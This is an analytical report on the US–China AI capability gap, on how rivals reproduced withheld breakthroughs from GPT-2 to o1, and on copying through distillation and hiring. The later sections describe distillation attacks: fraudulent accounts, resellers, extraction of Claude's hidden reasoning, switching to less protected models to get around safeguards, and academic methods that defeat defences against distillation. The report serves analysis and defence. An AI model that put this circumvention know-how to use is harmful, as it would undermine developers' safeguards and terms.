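It attributes a gap of six to seven months to Epoch AI, which compared Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This is the best-supported of the three, but it predates the strongest models on both sides, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Two articles from December give almost the same number. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and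 a half months earlier. The Epoch AI, ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours figures may all rest on the same index, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The figure of nine months has no named source. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated the gap for open models at three to six months. Tom's Hardware starts from that estimate and suggests that the gap would grow to nine months if the protection against distillation slowed Chinese developers further. This is a conditional forecast and shouldn't be cited as a measurement.

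The third estimate comes from Artificial Analysis, whose index gave Fable 5.2 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, 47. Those are real test results, but the company had recently changed the tests, adding some on which Chinese models do worse. An earlier change shows how much this can matter. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports August scores of 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 53 for GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* gives the same two models 51 and 39 on a later version of the index. The gap grew from 16% of the leader's score to 24% without either developer releasing anything. November's 18-point gap is so large that the new tests probably don't explain all of it, but it can't be compared directly with the gaps from the summer.

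Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, avoids this problem by using one fixed version of a related Artificial Analysis index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes his results. For each major open model since May 2024, he looks up when a closed model first scored as well. Most open models were two to six months behind at release. R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind, because it matched Claude Fable 5.1.

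On this measure the gap in late 2026 was among the smallest on record, the opposite of what the November headlines suggest. But Raschka's index has its own weakness, because developers have had longer to practise on its fixed set of tests, and the tests distinguish models less well as scores approach full marks. The index still put Fable 5.2 well ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, by 368 to 337.

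Timing also explains part of the reversal. Bloomberg Intelligence compared a new Chinese model with the best American models just before Anthropic released a better one, while Tom's Hardware made its comparison after Fable 5.2 had come out. If the gap changes only because of release timing, the next strong Chinese model should narrow it again. But if Chinese developers are running short of chips and of outputs to train on, Raschka's lag, which had reached 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, should keep growing well beyond the usual upper limit of six months.

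## How past AI breakthroughs were withheld and reproduced

Between 2019 and 2024, developers announced five well-documented advances while withholding at least part of what others needed to reproduce them. Rivals matched or came close to all five. How long they took and what they lacked at the start are better evidence of whether secrecy holds followers back than benchmark rankings, which show only how far behind they are.

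### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a coherent page of text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in eight million web pages. OpenAI published a paper and released a version less than a tenth of the size. It withheld the larger versions, the training text and the training code, explaining in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use such a model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but thought that its strategy would limit how many did so at first. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

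Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model the size of GPT-2 by June. He trained it for about a week on Google chips more powerful than OpenAI's machine, following the paper as closely as he could. At first he thought he had matched GPT-2, but he had made mistakes in testing, and with OpenAI's help he found that his copy was much worse. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) gives the results as perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and his model 43.79. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. Leahy blamed differences in his training set-up and settings, since he didn't have all the details of what OpenAI had done. He decided not to release the model.

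Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better in August, although neither had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that other researchers had built after GPT-2. They rebuilt the training text from the same source as OpenAI, web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues valued the computing time at about $50,000 and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test sets. They had tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about missing details, without success. They released their model partly to show how easily others could do the same.

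By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size copy. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) accepted in their final report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, that OpenAI could no longer rely on obscurity, since motivated people could replicate the results whatever it did. They had found little evidence of misuse. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model had slowed work on detecting fake text more than it had slowed copying. Other developers had already released larger models when the full GPT-2 came out, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

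Reproducing GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), estimates that the original model cost about $43,000 to train. In January 2026 he spent about $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests.

### GPT-3 and the long wait for a copy

OpenAI published GPT-3's design and many of its training settings in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, and the paper showed that a language model could learn many new tasks simply by being much larger. OpenAI never released the parameters, so customers could send text to the model through a paid service but couldn't run it themselves.

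In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how models similar to GPT-3 spread to other developers. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication, but didn't announce it for another year. Meta published the first successful deliberate copy, OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier counted a model as a copy only if it had the same design and scored within 2% of the original.

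Cottier estimates that the compute for GPT-3 cost $49 million, including trial and error, with a 90% interval from $15 million to $130 million. He estimates $6 million for Meta's OPT-175B, with an interval from $4 million to $10 million. Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. Some of the saving came from published methods and free software, but much of it came from better chips, which any project starting that late would have had, whether or not it was copying earlier work.

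The work was easier than the 23-month delay suggests. Most of that time passed before Meta began its project. By Cottier's account, the project took only 78 days, and Meta then waited about four months to publish the result.

For most developers, the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3 was compute, followed by a shortage of engineers who had trained models of that size. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to copy it with free compute from a cloud company and produced a model about a ninth of the size. Google and DeepMind already had the chips and the engineers. Cottier thinks they were held back because they didn't realise how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size.

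### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In November 2020 it won an international prediction contest by a wide margin. DeepMind described its approach in outline but didn't publish the full design until July 2021, when its paper was ready. Until then, outsiders knew some of the main kinds of component, and that a single network predicted the structure from the protein's sequence and those of related proteins. They didn't know how DeepMind arranged the components, how it scored the network's errors during training, or which training tricks mattered.

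An academic team at the University of Washington and elsewhere used this outline to build RoseTTAFold, and published it on the same day as DeepMind's paper. Epoch AI considers it a near-reproduction within seven months. On the contest's proteins, it scored about 80% on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The unpublished details might explain the ten-point gap, though the academics also had fewer people and less money.

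David Baker's team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took about half of AlphaFold 2's compute, but the comparison is shaky because the same calculation using the chips' top rated speed gives about twice AlphaFold 2's compute. Baker had already worked on protein structure for decades, and his group had come second in the contest that AlphaFold 2 won.

### GPT-4 and the end of detailed papers

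OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes test results but omits the model's size, design, training data, compute and training method. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons. OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and it quoted that line when it held back GPT-2.

Before the GPT-4 report, even companies that kept their models private had usually described how they built them. Cottier found that the developers of GPT-3-like models nearly always published the design and the main settings. He thought they did so to make their results believable and to attract researchers who want credit for their work. In late 2022, a few months before the GPT-4 report came out, he estimated a 70% chance that the three leading developers would become more secretive.

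Other developers have become more open or more closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but Epoch AI notes that by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones to itself. The Chinese search company Baidu became more open, releasing an open model after DeepSeek's success with R1.

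OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's design, so rivals could try to match its results but could not copy it exactly. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index after nearly a year, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B did so after 16 months. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites Stanford University estimates that the compute used for training cost $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama was the better model, so some of the extra money went toward surpassing GPT-4 rather than matching it.

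OpenAI's head start with GPT-4 was longer than the gap between public releases. GPT-4 finished training 218 days (about seven months) before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, and Claude 3 Opus came out nearly twelve months after GPT-4's release. That puts OpenAI about 19 months ahead, minus however long Anthropic held its own model back.

GPT-4 held its lead for a long time after OpenAI published its most secretive report yet, which is consistent with secrecy slowing rivals down. But rivals also had to find the money and chips for a much larger training run, and most of them didn't start serious work until after ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022. We can't tell from GPT-4 alone how much of the lead was due to secrecy.

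### o1 and DeepSeek's answer

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach the model to think before answering. It published charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. It withheld the details of the training and hid the model's reasoning from users, who saw only a summary. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

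DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. Users could read R1's full reasoning, and anyone could download its parameters. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it had trained the model, but not the training data or the code.

R1 was about as good as o1 on tests of mathematics and science. It was 12.1 points behind on Cloutier and colleagues' broader set of tests for reasoning models, but DeepSeek's updated version closed that gap in May 2025. R1 was also far cheaper to use. Taboga gives its price as $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $60 for the o1 preview.

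DeepSeek had shown a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1. Other companies may have been even quicker in private. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic built a working reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, though Anthropic didn't release one until February 2025. If this hearsay is true, Anthropic had probably already done much of the groundwork.

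### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3, a large model that it had already trained to predict text. It first tried reinforcement learning alone, in an experiment called R1-Zero, which went through the same cycle many thousands of times:

1. The model received a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a programming task.
2. It wrote a group of separate attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
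3. A simple program rewarded the attempts with correct answers, and also rewarded those that kept the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.
4. DeepSeek compared each attempt with the rest of its group and adjusted the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison uses a short formula:

advantage = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

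If two of eight attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model learns a lot from rare successes. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard. Earlier methods needed a second large network to predict how well each attempt would do. Using the group's average instead saves the compute for that network.

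Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason, but it began to write longer solutions, check its work and backtrack when something went wrong. Its accuracy on problems from a contest for strong American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages halfway through.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore used four stages. It first trained V3 on several thousand examples of clear, readable reasoning. Next came reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then had this model write a large number of solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and factual questions, and trained V3 again on the whole collection. In a final round of reinforcement learning, programs still scored the problems with checkable answers, while other models, trained on people's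 preferences, judged whether the remaining answers were helpful and harmless. (DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to teach smaller models.)

DeepSeek's published method was simpler than many outsiders had expected. In 2023 OpenAI published research on rewarding each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and some researchers guessed that o1 depended on this, or on searching through many possible lines of reasoning as a chess program searches through moves. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both without success.

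The reinforcement learning used about $294,000 of compute, according to a later peer-reviewed account that Taboga cites, and training V3 had cost about $5.6 million. If both figures are right, a company with a strong model could add reasoning for about 5% of what the model cost to train. But both figures come from DeepSeek, and outside analysts have questioned its cost claims. The V3 figure also leaves out earlier research and trial runs, which are usually most of what a developer spends.

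Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as much, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute. The real ratio is higher if OpenAI's reinforcement learning used a lot of compute, and lower if OpenAI started from a smaller model. On Epoch AI's assumptions, nearly all of o1's compute went into training GPT-4o, just as nearly all of R1's went into training its base model, V3. The tenfold difference therefore mostly reflects how efficiently DeepSeek had trained V3, and is weak evidence of how much compute it takes to copy the reasoning.

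### What rivals learn from an announcement

Epoch AI compares the spread of reasoning models to the four-minute mile. Once one developer makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and work on repeating it.

A company usually has many promising ideas and can't tell which will work. Suppose it divides its research budget equally among five, and a rival announces a success with one of them. The company can move its whole budget to that idea and perhaps progress five times as fast, even if the rival reveals nothing else about its method. Managers who had refused to pay for a large experiment may also approve it now. OpenAI's charts for o1 were particularly helpful to rivals because they showed that more reinforcement learning would keep producing better results.

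GPT-3 had a similar effect on developers that could already afford to build it. Cottier found that publicity about what the model could do was the most important accelerating factor, ahead of donated compute and free software. He estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published GPT-3 and the research behind it, another six months would have passed before anyone else made the same discovery. His 90% interval runs from one to 18 months, so the estimate is little more than an informed guess.

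The running comparison also shows how easy it is to exaggerate the effect. Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954, and John Landy did the same 46 days later. But Landy had been within about two seconds of that time for more than a year, so he might have succeeded that summer anyway. Many AI developers that followed another's breakthrough were in a similar position. DeepMind researchers had started work on larger language models before GPT-3 came out. By mid-2024, Cloutier and colleagues write, every major developer was publishing research on giving models more time to think. In February of that year, seven months before o1 came out, DeepSeek had already described the group comparison it used for R1.

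### Whether secrecy caused the delays

The table counts months from the public announcement of each advance.

| Advance | Follower | Months later | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Leahy's model | 4 | Much worse |
| GPT-2 | Brown University students' model | 6 | Similar on most tests |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | DeepMind's Gopher | 7, but 18 until DeepMind announced it | Better |
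| GPT-3 | Meta's OPT-175B | 23 | About equal |
| AlphaFold 2 (November 2020) | RoseTTAFold | 7 | About 80% against 90% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | 12 | Better |
| GPT-4 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | Better |
| o1 (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Equal in maths and science, behind overall |
| o1 | Updated R1 | 8.5 | About equal |

The time others took to reproduce OpenAI's models doesn't match how much OpenAI kept secret. Among the language models it kept closed, GPT-3 had the most informative paper, yet nobody published a close copy for almost two years. OpenAI revealed much less about o1, but DeepSeek came close in four months. The cost of the final training run better explains which models took longer. Followers needed tens of thousands of dollars for GPT-2, millions for GPT-3 and probably tens of millions or more for GPT-4. Adding reasoning cost little for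 a company that already had a good model.

Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 also suggest that hiding technical details delays a capable rival only slightly. If OpenAI had published its training code, he thinks, EleutherAI would have finished its smaller model about two months sooner, and Meta would have saved only two weeks. Publishing all the settings saves a copier about 8% of its compute. These estimates are rough, but the delays are much shorter than the six months he estimates for hiding the discovery altogether. A company that announces its success but withholds the technical details may therefore have revealed the more valuable secret. But companies need to sell their models, which is hard to do without revealing what the models can do.

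Details matter more to weaker followers. Leahy had better hardware than OpenAI and still produced a much worse model, while the Brown students could build on Grover's published code. Even for strong companies, two weeks may be too low an estimate today, because Meta could work from GPT-3's published design, and no developer has published that much about a leading closed model since GPT-4.

If a rival started early, the number in the table is also shorter than the time it took to reproduce the advance. DeepSeek, for example, didn't invent and train a reasoning model from nothing in 130 days. That weakens o1 as evidence that rivals can quickly copy a secret, but it doesn't support the claim that secrecy protects a lead, because a secret gives its owner little advantage if several competitors are about to discover the same thing.

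A larger problem is that the table mostly contains successes, because companies rarely announce that they spent a year trying to copy a rival and gave up. Leahy's poor result is on record because he had already told everyone about his model, and EleutherAI's is on record because the group worked in public. If ten companies try to match an advance and the fastest takes four months, the table shows four months even if the other nine need two years or never manage it. Some quick successes are missing too. For example, some groups told OpenAI privately that they had replicated GPT-2.

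The five cases also exclude the best-kept secrets, because all five began with a public announcement. A company might have found a training method in 2023 that made its models steadily better and never mentioned it. The cases therefore can't show how long a secret lasts when nobody outside the company knows it exists.

### What investors made of R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices might show whether investors expect technical leads to last. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared price changes around the releases of two Chinese models close to the frontier, R1 and Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 (July 2026). The main American share indices fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies lost value.

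| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | not traded | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | not traded | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | not traded | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not traded | −35.1% |

R1 hurt chip makers' share prices most. Investors had heard that DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a few million dollars, and many concluded that the industry would need fewer chips than they had thought. That conclusion was about the value of compute, not about whether OpenAI could stay ahead. It was also a poor forecast, because Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the year to April 2026.

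Kimi K3's price was about half that of OpenAI's best model, but it needed many tokens for each task, so the actual saving was less than half. This time the shares that fell most were those of Zhipu AI, which had previously had the highest-scoring open model, and MiniMax. Investors may have decided that a lead among open models was worth little if a competitor could end it so suddenly. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, fell by less than 1.5%.

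OpenAI and Anthropic lost much less than Zhipu AI. Investors may have expected them to pull ahead again, or may have thought their value didn't depend on having the best model. Either belief would produce much the same prices. Taboga favours the second explanation. He argues that customers pay for a whole service, including software, security guarantees and reliable capacity, and that switching providers is inconvenient. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of the release because it lacked the capacity to serve them all.

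The price changes are also poor evidence that the two releases caused the losses, and Taboga presents them only as a description. Companies were reporting their earnings in both periods. In July 2026, chip shares were already falling, and fighting between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga did not try to separate the effect of the models from that of other news. He also had to choose which days to count, and for R1 he started four days after the release, when prices began to move. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few trades can move the price.

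## Copying through model outputs, staff moves and theft

The followers in those five cases rebuilt advances mostly from announcements, papers and their own experiments. A company can also copy a rival more directly by training on its model's answers, hiring its employees or taking its confidential files. In 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). If that is true, DeepSeek's 130-day response to o1 is weaker evidence that a company can rebuild a secret method from hints.

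### Learning from a stronger model's answers

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. The developer needs only the access any customer has, and the teacher's parameters, or weights, stay on its owner's computers. Answers with the reasoning written out are the most valuable, which is one reason OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary. A teacher can also write practice problems, grade a student's attempts or clean up data from elsewhere.

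DeepSeek measured how much a student can learn this way, using R1 as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training several open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had assembled for R1 itself. Epoch AI says the students learned from R1's full probabilities, but the paper mentions only generated text. An outside customer could therefore do the same with any model that shows its reasoning.

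| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

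AIME is the high-school contest on which DeepSeek also tested R1-Zero, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier contest problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four possible answers. The largest Qwen student came fairly close to R1 with about a twentieth of its parameters. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, however, so running the student took not much less computation. Even the smallest Qwen student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o.

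Some abilities declined much more than others. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 36% of its score on AIME. On GPQA, it did little better than guessing, which would score 25%. This is probably because a method for working through algebra fits into a small model more easily than a large body of scientific facts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to do worse on questions that require recall.

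The students differed in their starting models as well as their size. The two smallest started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, which probably raised their maths scores. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse on AIME than the Qwen student with 32 billion, so the choice of starting model matters too.

### Why a follower still needs its own reinforcement learning

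DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples. That version scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled version. For a developer with a small model and access to a strong one, imitation was cheaper and produced better results than reinforcement learning.

But someone has to train the teacher first, and R1, the teacher here, got much of its ability from reinforcement learning. No student in the table matched R1 on any of the three tests. DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning would have improved the students substantially, and wrote that going beyond existing abilities may take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

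In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, argues that distilling can save a follower a good deal of work, but that the follower still has to pay for reinforcement learning. In that stage a model learns from its own attempts, so another model's answers can't take their place. Producing those attempts also uses most of the compute.

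Imitation can even harm a student model that is already good. In *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026), several frontier models solved programming tasks, and the researchers kept the solutions that passed hidden tests. Training competent students to imitate those solutions did not help or made them worse, but using the same material as problems with checkable answers for reinforcement learning improved them. A strong teacher is therefore still useful to an advanced follower, but more for supplying exercises than for providing solutions to imitate.

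### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the access allegedly came through resellers with so many accounts that closing one made little difference. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

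In September Anthropic made accusations against seven Chinese developers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five of them, totaling about 190 million exchanges.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
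| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are a poor guide to who relied on Claude most because they cover very different periods. DeepSeek's count comes from only two weeks, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's. The rise from 16 million to 190 million is also hard to interpret because Anthropic was watching more companies and had probably become better at detecting them.

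An exchange also does not always become a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu AI used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had collected earlier. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers believing Kimi had written them, and Moonshot kept some of the exchanges for training.

In an outside assessment of the February figures, Lambert thought that 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The exchanges attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot might amount to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, which he thought could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies, because fitting another model's answers into a training process is itself a research problem and sometimes makes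 the model being trained worse. His judgement of DeepSeek may need revising, because its alleged total for two weeks in July was 80 times the February figure.

### The replies, and what outsiders can check

China has rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Zhipu AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked it about Anthropic's claims in October. DeepSeek had answered OpenAI's earlier accusation in documents published with the peer-reviewed R1 paper in September 2025. It denied that R1 had learned from reasoning generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included some of those models' answers.

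Outsiders can't check the numbers, because Anthropic has published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and from data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. According to Just Security, OpenAI has similarly claimed that DeepSeek employees wrote software to collect American models' outputs automatically and found ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

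These accounts support one another, but the companies making them share an interest. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses. It also supports export controls on chips, and argues that Chinese progress depends in significant part on copying, even where it looks like evidence against the controls. These interests don't make the accusations false, and the accusations are specific enough for the accused companies to answer.

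Some outside analysts look for signs of copying by finding words and phrases that one model uses unusually often and checking which other models share them. Epoch AI mentions one such comparison, which seemed to show that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much to read into such evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Two models can also share a habit because both learned from the same AI-written web pages.

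American developers learn from Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its model Inkling. K2.5 is an open model, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use it.

### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic has encrypted Claude's reasoning for some time, but distillers found ways to make Claude reveal it. The company responded by improving the software that detects such requests, closing accounts faster, and limiting what customers can do with the encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that accounts opened since 31 August cannot change the earlier part of a conversation and send it back with the reasoning that followed. In November Anthropic extended the rule to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 through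 its API. On its newest models, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it.

On 12 October Anthropic claimed that its defences had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extract by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* adds that on some days the remainder was too small to measure. But Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so if some distillers had learned to look like ordinary customers, these figures would overstate the defences' success. Anthropic said that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the defences, and that it expects distillers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

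Even a large cut may leave enough data to be useful. If the same percentages applied to the 190 million exchanges in the September accusations, between 1.9 and 19 million would remain, and DeepSeek trained its student models on 800,000 examples. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's claim concerns only reasoning and many exchanges never become training examples. Still, it suggests that a careful distiller could manage with far fewer exchanges than these companies were collecting.

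Distillers can also buy model outputs that they can't extract themselves. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of conversations between Claude and users who had reached it through other companies' services. It also accuses MiniMax of running its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' conversations with American models. Closing suspicious accounts does little to stop this trade, since the people having the conversations may be ordinary users. Hiding the models' reasoning should make the records less valuable, but they would still contain the answers.

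A distiller can also switch to a less protected teacher. According to Anthropic, Zhipu AI tried to distil cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable while developing GLM-5.3, gave up because of the safeguards, and used an older Claude model and another American company's best model instead. A US government testing centre later rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. One company's defences may therefore mostly push distillers to other models, unless its competitors adopt similar defences.

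Academic experiments also suggest that defences against distillation may be weaker than they look. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that student models, including more capable ones, got worse when they trained on reasoning that the teacher's owner had rewritten to be less instructive. But earlier researchers had usually tested such defences on a passive student, which gives every answer equal weight. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) let the student concentrate on the answers that helped it most, and its accuracy on mathematics problems rose by roughly half against the best defences. A real distiller could do more, for example by asking new questions. Allouah and colleagues also found that students gained some ability from the summaries of reasoning that commercial models show to customers.

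### What the defences cost

Anthropic's measures against copying also affect honest customers. Some programs shorten or rewrite the earlier part of a long conversation to save space, and developers have had to change them to avoid error messages. Developers can choose to discard the affected reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that the model may then use significantly more tokens. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, though only in categories where fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests are blocked by mistake. At that rate, a customer sending a million legitimate requests a day could have up to a thousand of them blocked.

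Anthropic says it has also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Changing the answers themselves to hinder copying would take more computing time. The defence that Allouah and colleagues propose raised the teacher model's computing time by a factor of about 1.6 on one set of problems, compared with 2.9 for the leading alternative. They also found that rewriting answers can badly damage the quality of the reasoning customers see.

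When companies hide a model's reasoning, researchers lose a source of evidence. Lambert recalls that prominent early work on reasoning models used the reasoning that Google's Gemini showed users before Google hid it. Outsiders who study how a closed model reached an answer, including whether it reasoned honestly, now have to rely on a summary. The rules against distillation also apply to more than large foreign companies, since American developers' terms of service have long forbidden customers to train competing models on model outputs. Academics worried about this in 2022 and 2023, though Lambert knows of no action against a small developer.

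### Researchers who change employer

A distiller learns what a model can do, but a researcher who helped build the model also knows how the company built it and what failed along the way. In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models were poorly received, Meta tried to buy a lot of this knowledge at once. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. It then hired more than a dozen researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

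About a year later, Meta's best model was still six or seven months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The new staff may have stopped it from falling further behind, but their effect can't be separated from that of Meta's enormous spending on compute. Two of the researchers also returned to OpenAI within weeks of joining, taking some of the knowledge with them. The case suggests that a company can buy a place among the followers, but it offers little evidence that hiring alone can put a company in the lead.

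Staff moves don't consistently favour followers either. Epoch AI points out that some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, while others move from poorer companies and universities to the richest developers. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there, which limits how much know-how reaches China through returning researchers.

Most American frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the law does little to stop researchers from moving between them because the state doesn't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Researchers who move can take their skills and experience with them but not their employer's files or trade secrets, and it is often unclear whether something they know is general experience or a trade secret.

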